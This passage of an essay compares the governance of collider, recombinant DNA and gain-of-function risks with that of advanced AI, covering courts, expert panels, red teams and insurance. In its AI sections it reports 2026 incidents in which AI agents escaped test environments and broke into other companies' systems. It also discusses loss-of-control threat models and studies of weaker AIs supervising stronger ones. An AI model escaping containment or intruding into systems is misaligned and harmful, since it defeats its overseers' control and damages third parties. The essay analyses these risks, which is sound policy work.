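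Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offered a more substantial alternative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They agree that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organizations change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They therefore put more weight on reforming institutions and making society resilient, so that a misused or faulty system does less damage.

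The two sides disagree mainly about whether faster progress in the laboratory would quickly lead to power outside it. If hospitals, armies and companies take years to adopt each advance, a 90-day wait would accomplish little and resilience would matter more. Slow adoption offers less protection if an AI system can act directly through the internet, as some did when they broke into real companies' computers in 2026. The waiting period and better defenses are compatible, and the defenses would be worth having on either view.

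### Judging a company from evidence it controls

The best outside evidence about the speed of progress also appeared in November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

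Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason if rapid progress is itself the danger. But the redactions prevent readers from checking METR's interpretation of the data or testing it against other explanations, whereas outsiders found mistakes in Brookhaven's safety report because the laboratory had published the calculations.

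METR's access still let it improve on Anthropic's own account. It concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which readers could hardly have discovered from the report alone.

The assessment does not settle the dispute over pacing, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where Kapoor and his co-authors also expect rapid improvement. Refuting them would require evidence of similar acceleration in open-ended work or in AI's effects on the world. The measured speed-up could reduce the time available to notice and correct a mistake, but it is not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

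Five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. Anthropic had written the threshold, held the data and decided itself that the threshold had been met. In an amended filing for its stock market listing, it said it based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

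## What the cases share, where they differ and how far they carry over to AI

The table compares the five disputes.

| | Recombinant DNA | RHIC | LHC | Gain-of-function research | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feared mechanism | Altered bacteria escape and spread disease or tumor genes | A strangelet converts the Earth | A stable black hole grows inside the Earth | An altered virus escapes and starts a pandemic | People misuse AI systems or lose control of them |
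| Main reviewers | NIH and its advisers; a citizen board in Cambridge | Four physicists chosen by the laboratory | Panels set up by CERN | NSABB, a consulting firm and HHS | The developers, with some outside testers |
| Who had to make the case | Researchers, until tests reassured NIH | Objectors | Objectors | Mostly objectors at first; researchers under the 2026 policy | Objectors in court; developers must assess and disclose risks |
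| Standard applied | Containment matched to estimated risk | Theory, supported by cosmic-ray limits | Theory and evidence from stars; in Germany, a coherent account of the danger | Risks weighed against benefits, then a ban based on likely results | "Foreseeable and material" risk, judged largely by the companies |
| Treatment of the expert minority | Heard, with little say | Answered in print, with no formal role | Answered in print, with no formal role | Large enough to help win a pause | Includes leaders of the companies; a judge excluded testimony on extinction |
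| Outcome | Partial moratorium, strict rules, then looser ones | Ran from 2000 | Ran after courts dismissed the suits | Pause in 2014, case-by-case review from 2017, funding ban in 2026 | Disclosure laws and one brief withdrawal of two models |

Judges mostly ruled on procedure. In 1985 NIH lost because it had written only one sentence about dispersal, and the Army lost because it had written only one paragraph about environmental effects. Wagner lost because the United States did not control the LHC. None of these rulings depended on whether the feared disaster could happen. This kept judges from making scientific mistakes, but a court that checks only the paperwork can stop a harmless experiment or allow a dangerous one, depending on how thorough the paperwork is.

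Agencies acted mainly by attaching conditions to grants, as they did in 1976, 2014 and 2026. They could do this much faster than Congress could pass a law. None of these measures fully covered laboratories without federal funding. Cambridge avoided this gap with an ordinance that applied to everyone in the city.

NIH loosened its rules on recombinant DNA after researchers had tested some of the original fears, while the government tightened its rules on viruses after COVID-19, a pandemic whose origin nobody had established. But the pandemic showed how much damage a new respiratory virus can do, which is a legitimate reason to tolerate less risk.

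### Agencies that judge their own experiments

NIH, the Army and the Energy Department all assessed the dangers of work they were paying for. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* describes this arrangement as a moral hazard, because an agency enjoys the benefits of its experiment while everyone else shares the risk. Agencies usually answer for their mistakes afterward, in hearings and lawsuits, but if an experiment ended the world, nobody would be left to hold them to account. Kapusta recalls that physicists at Berkeley joked in the 1970s that if the Bevalac destroyed the planet, no physicist would be around to take the blame.

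Johnson's article considers when private citizens should be able to sue an agency before it runs a dangerous experiment. In a book proposal, he argues that science's job is to explore nature and the law's job is to keep people safe from one another, so if an experiment destroyed the Earth, the failure would be the law's. This view assigns scientists too little responsibility, since other physicists found the main gaps in the Brookhaven safety case.

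In February 2014, Johnson and Michael Baram, an emeritus law professor at Boston University, used an article in the International Business Times to ask a new federal commission to review the risks of RHIC. Congress had just created the nine-member commission to judge whether the Energy Department's laboratories were worth their cost. RHIC was entering its 15th year, although the safety report had assumed it would run for ten, and upgrades would soon let it produce collisions at 20 times the rate in the original design.

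The two law professors also worried about a plan to run the collider at low energy. RHIC would spend three weeks at 7.3 billion electronvolts (GeV) per proton or neutron in each beam, compared with a design energy of 100 GeV (Zyga, 2014, *What are the chances that a particle collider's strangelets will destroy the Earth?*). According to the 1999 safety report, the most dangerous collisions were probably those at considerably lower energy than RHIC's.

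This worry was weaker than it sounds. Dar and colleagues had noted that physicists had already fired heavy nuclei at stationary targets without disaster. Any new danger at RHIC had to come from its higher energy or from colliding two beams instead of hitting a stationary target. Energy was not a new risk at 7.3 GeV, because CERN's earlier experiments had reached slightly more. The Brookhaven committee had allowed for the difference between beams and stationary targets when it used low-energy collisions on the Moon to put the risk below one in 50 billion. Twenty times as many collisions would raise that limit to one in 2.5 billion.

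Johnson told Zyga that RHIC's safety assessment had lacked independence and was "woefully outdated", but that he could not say whether RHIC should shut down. His criticisms were a good reason for a new review, but the commission was not an ideal reviewer. The law barred employees of the department and its contractors from serving on it, but did not clearly bar scientists who hoped to use the laboratories' data.

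### Whether only insiders know enough

Physicists had already replied to Johnson's 2009 article on the LHC. In *Law and the end of the world*, Cartlidge (2010) quoted Don Lincoln, a physicist at Fermilab, who thought judges and jurors would need to understand the science fully and said he would hate to see a project's fate "rest on a silver tongue instead of a scientific fact". John Ellis of CERN did not see how a court could avoid asking whether the science was right. He also corrected Johnson's claim that the LHC would create particles that had not existed since the Big Bang, pointing out that cosmic rays produce them all the time.

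The physicists were right that an outsider can easily get the details wrong. But the people who know most about an experiment are often the ones who most want it to go ahead, as the physicist Francesco Calogero acknowledged in an essay on RHIC. Arvidsson (2023), a thesis on the collider suits, also lists the lack of disinterested experts among the main obstacles to judicial review.

Adrian Kent's work suggests a way around this problem. He was not part of the Brookhaven project, but he knew enough physics to notice that its safety report had treated an improbable disaster as an acceptable one. A reviewer must be able to follow the calculations but need not have spent a career on the machine. Kent told Cartlidge that independent experts should assess an experiment before anyone builds it, and that it should proceed only if the risk is below an agreed limit.

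### The science court

In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, proposed a way to get less partisan scientific advice. Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, describes his aim as making scientific assessment by non-scientists more objective. In the mid-1970s Kantrowitz led a presidential task force that worked out a procedure:

1. Each side in a dispute puts forward experts to argue for its factual claims.
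2. The experts question one another.
3. A panel of scientists from neighboring fields, with no part in the dispute, decides what is known and what is not.
4. The panel publishes its findings, which have no legal force and stand only until new evidence appears.

Elected officials would still decide what to do. In *Science Courts*, Field quotes a supporter who admitted having "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth". The procedure was meant to give officials technical findings they could defend.

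A science court would suit some catastrophe claims. In the LHC dispute, a panel of astronomers could have judged whether the white dwarfs were as old and as weakly magnetic as the safety argument required. The panel would not have decided how much risk was acceptable.

Only one serious attempt has been made to hold a science court, and the court never met. Governor Rudy Perpich proposed it in 1977, when two electric utilities wanted to build a 172-mile high-voltage line across western Minnesota and farmers feared for their health and safety. The farmers were also angry about losing land and doubted that anyone needed the line, and a panel limited to scientific facts could not have settled either complaint.

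The referee would also have difficulty getting both sides to state their claims in a form that a panel could test. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, noted that the two sides are usually hostile and that the referee cannot punish them for refusing to cooperate. Each side could phrase its claims so that nobody could test them. Mazur tried to arrange an exchange between experts on power lines to find out whether a referee could do the job.

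The citizens' board in Cambridge succeeded in a similar role, although its members were not scientists. One likely reason is that the city council could ban the research, so Harvard and its critics both had to persuade the board. The Minnesota court's findings would not have been binding, so each side had less reason to take part.

### Opposing teams and standing panels

Calogero (2001), in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, proposed a less formal contest. A "red team" would argue that an experiment was dangerous, and the "blue team" responsible for the objective assessment could reply that the argument needed too many far-fetched assumptions. Calogero understood that regulators of nuclear power plants already worked in roughly this way, with the builder organizing one team and the licensing authority the other.

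He also wanted the teams to work before an experiment became too expensive to cancel, and thought it would be disturbing to spend less than a few percent of the experiment's cost on studying the danger. The LHC cost about €6.3 billion, so 2 percent would have been €126 million. Five people wrote its 2008 safety report, and only one of them was from outside CERN.

No collider laboratory set up opposing teams, but Dar and colleagues and the Brookhaven committee unintentionally played a similar role by finding weaknesses in each other's arguments. Marc Lipsitch and Ron Fouchier's exchange over bird flu was less conclusive. The two men identified the assumptions behind most of the gap between their estimates, such as how well quarantine works, but neither could show that his figure was right. Opposing teams seem better at finding weak steps in an argument than at producing a reliable probability.

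A standing panel could review many experiments and learn from them. Judge Richard Posner proposed a federal board with the power to forbid projects, and the Environmental Law Institute's *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe* also supports a public panel of experts. Posner also wanted law schools to train more lawyers comfortable with science. Kapusta called this a splendid idea, but observed that the few law students with scientific training mostly go into patent law, which pays well.

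France set up an independent panel on major risks under President François Mitterrand. According to Calogero, the panel could choose its own subjects and publish without the government's permission. It chose to examine a plan to run a high-speed railway close to a nuclear power station. Soon afterward, parliament abolished the panel without explanation, through a one-line addition to a budget bill. Calogero suspected that the politics of the railway route were responsible.

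The American panel that reviewed dangerous virus research under the 2017 rules had a different weakness, because it could consider only the few projects that funding agencies sent it. A useful panel must therefore be able to choose its own cases and be hard to abolish. The board planned under the 2026 policy would be allowed to audit researchers' statements, which gives it some power to choose its cases, but a later president could withdraw the executive policy it depends on.

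### Liability insurance

Another proposal is to make laboratories and companies insure the public against the harm they might cause. Insurers would charge careless operators more, so operators would save money by being safer.

Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has required operators of American nuclear power plants to carry insurance but has limited how much they can owe for an accident. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid out about $70 million, far less than the limit. The system coped with a serious accident that released little radiation, but because of the limit, no insurer has had to price the worst possible accident.

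For a catastrophe claim, the premium would depend on whose estimate the insurer believed. Suppose an altered flu virus would kill 17 million people, about the lowest toll consistent with Lipsitch and Inglesby's assumptions, and value each life at $5 million. Their lowest annual risk for one laboratory gives a premium, before the insurer's costs and profit, of

0.0001 × 17 million × $5 million = $8.5 billion a year.

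Fouchier's highest estimate for his own laboratory gives

3 × 10⁻¹¹ × 17 million × $5 million ≈ $2,550 a year.

Insurance would thus leave an underwriter to judge the scientific dispute. It would also fail in the worst case, because a claim for 17 million deaths would come to $85 trillion, more than any insurer could pay. It could still help with smaller accidents, for which insurers have records and can send inspectors.

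### How far the analogy with AI holds

Johnson thought his approach to the LHC could also work for AI, according to Cartlidge. Lincoln, however, doubted that American courts were suited to scientific questions of any kind. Some of the earlier cases are better analogies for AI than others.

The collider cases are a poor guide to assessing the evidence about AI. Physicists could point out that the Moon and old stars had survived similar collisions with cosmic rays, and defenders of recombinant DNA could argue that genes had always moved between organisms. There is no comparable natural record for advanced AI. The nearest precedent may be the spread of humans, which harmed many other large animals.

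Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. In 2025 Max Tegmark, who had earlier studied the risk from colliders, and three of his students at MIT proposed that AI developers follow this example. Developers would estimate the chance that people lose control of a highly capable system, which the paper calls the "Compton constant" after the physicist Arthur Compton. Tegmark and his students studied games in which a weaker AI system tries to supervise a stronger one. The games provide real data, but nobody knows how well they predict what would happen with a system that does not yet exist, whereas the physicists in 1945 knew the main reactions they had to consider.

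AI also changes more than a collider does. Calogero distinguished between two kinds of uncertainty about RHIC. Whether dangerous strangelets can exist is fixed but unknown, while whether a particular collision makes one is a matter of chance. If they cannot exist, RHIC cannot make one however long it runs. Each new AI system, however, may be able to do things that earlier ones could not, so evidence that one system was safe is less relevant to its successors.

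Suppose the first generation of a technology has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe and each later generation is ten times as dangerous. The first four generations together would have a risk of about 0.1 percent, but the sixth alone would have a risk of 10 percent. Even if the first five caused no catastrophe, that record would give people little reason to trust the sixth. Gradual progress does have one advantage, which is that a weaker system may reveal a problem before a stronger one makes it deadly. Rainer Plaga wanted CERN to raise the LHC's energy in steps for the same reason.

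Control over funding gives governments less power over AI than it gave them over biology. Most of the leading developers are private companies with their own money, so an agency cannot stop them by withholding grants, and NEPA would not normally apply to them. Paul Berg argued in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists at publicly funded institutions should work with the public on rules as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer announced such a pause, whereas scientists had observed the narrower moratorium that Berg's committee requested in 1974.

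Competition between countries makes AI development even harder to stop. Governments expect military advantages from AI, whereas no country stood to gain one by being the first to turn on a collider like the LHC. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program shows the risk of relying on agreements that nobody can check, although inspectors would probably find a giant data center more easily than a hidden microbiology laboratory.

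If dangerous AI became cheap, a limit that was safe for one large project could become unsafe when many people relied on it. Calogero would probably have approved a worthwhile project with a risk of total catastrophe below one in a trillion per year. He was much more concerned about dangerous work that a few people could do on a small scale. If each of eight billion people ran an independent risk of one in a trillion, the total would be

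8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻¹² = 0.8 percent a year,

or about 55 percent over a century.

As with recombinant DNA, some of the people building AI have warned about it. The Berg letter asked for a halt to experiments that some of its signatories wanted to do, and in 2026 the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in their own field. At CERN, by contrast, the builders insisted that the collider was safe. The usual complaint that insiders hide danger to protect their work does not apply when the builders themselves give the warning. AI companies may still want rules that favor them, but their employees have less to gain from such rules, and many of them also signed a warning.

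AI also has a record of real incidents, which the collider critics never had. Roy Curtiss's method for recombinant DNA, which divided an accident into escape, survival and harm, can be adapted to it:

P(catastrophe) = P(loss of control) × P(people cannot regain it, given the loss) × P(mass death, given both).

The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other companies' systems, provide evidence about the first factor and a little about the second, since people regained control. Nobody has data on the third. Biologists in the 1970s were in a similar position until NIH ran its polyoma experiment. AI developers can test for dangerous abilities on isolated computers, but several of the incidents began in tests that were supposed to be isolated.

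Some researchers would reject the collider analogy. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's effects to depend mainly on how quickly people and organizations adopt it. If they are right, there will be no single moment, like the start of a collider, when a judge or an agency has to make an irreversible choice. Bridges and boilers, which people made safer by learning from accidents, would be better precedents. The collider cases would be more relevant if AI systems could rapidly improve their successors and escape human control, because the first serious accident might then end the chance to learn from accidents. Anyone who chooses between these analogies is therefore taking a position on much of what is in dispute.

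### Why a run of false alarms proves little

The feared disasters from K-12 bacteria, Berkeley's frost experiment, the Bevalac, RHIC and the LHC have not happened. It is natural to conclude that the next warning will also be wrong, but five cases are very few. If each warning had had a 45 percent chance of being right, all five would still have failed about one time in 20:

(1 − 0.45)⁵ ≈ 0.05.

Better reasons for thinking those five activities safe come from the details of each case. For example, K-12 bacteria survive poorly outside the laboratory, and white dwarfs still exist. None of those details applies to AI or to an altered flu virus.

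Counting false alarms is even less informative when the warning is about extinction. If one such warning had been right, nobody would be alive to record it, so any historian would find that every past warning of extinction had been false, whether such warnings are right once in a billion times or once in three. People who watched a collider start did learn that it had not destroyed the world at once, but they can't treat past warnings as a fair sample of how such warnings turn out.

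Disasters that leave survivors are easier to learn from. An epidemic caused by recombinant bacteria would have left many witnesses, so decades of work with E. coli K-12 without a known epidemic are evidence that the work is safe. The record may still be unclear, as it is for the origin of COVID-19.

Warnings about AI include both a cyberattack that kills 60 people, which would be investigated and might lead to better rules, and a loss of control that kills everyone, which would leave nobody to learn from it. Records of smaller failures and near misses are therefore the most useful, provided that companies report them honestly and outsiders can examine the evidence.
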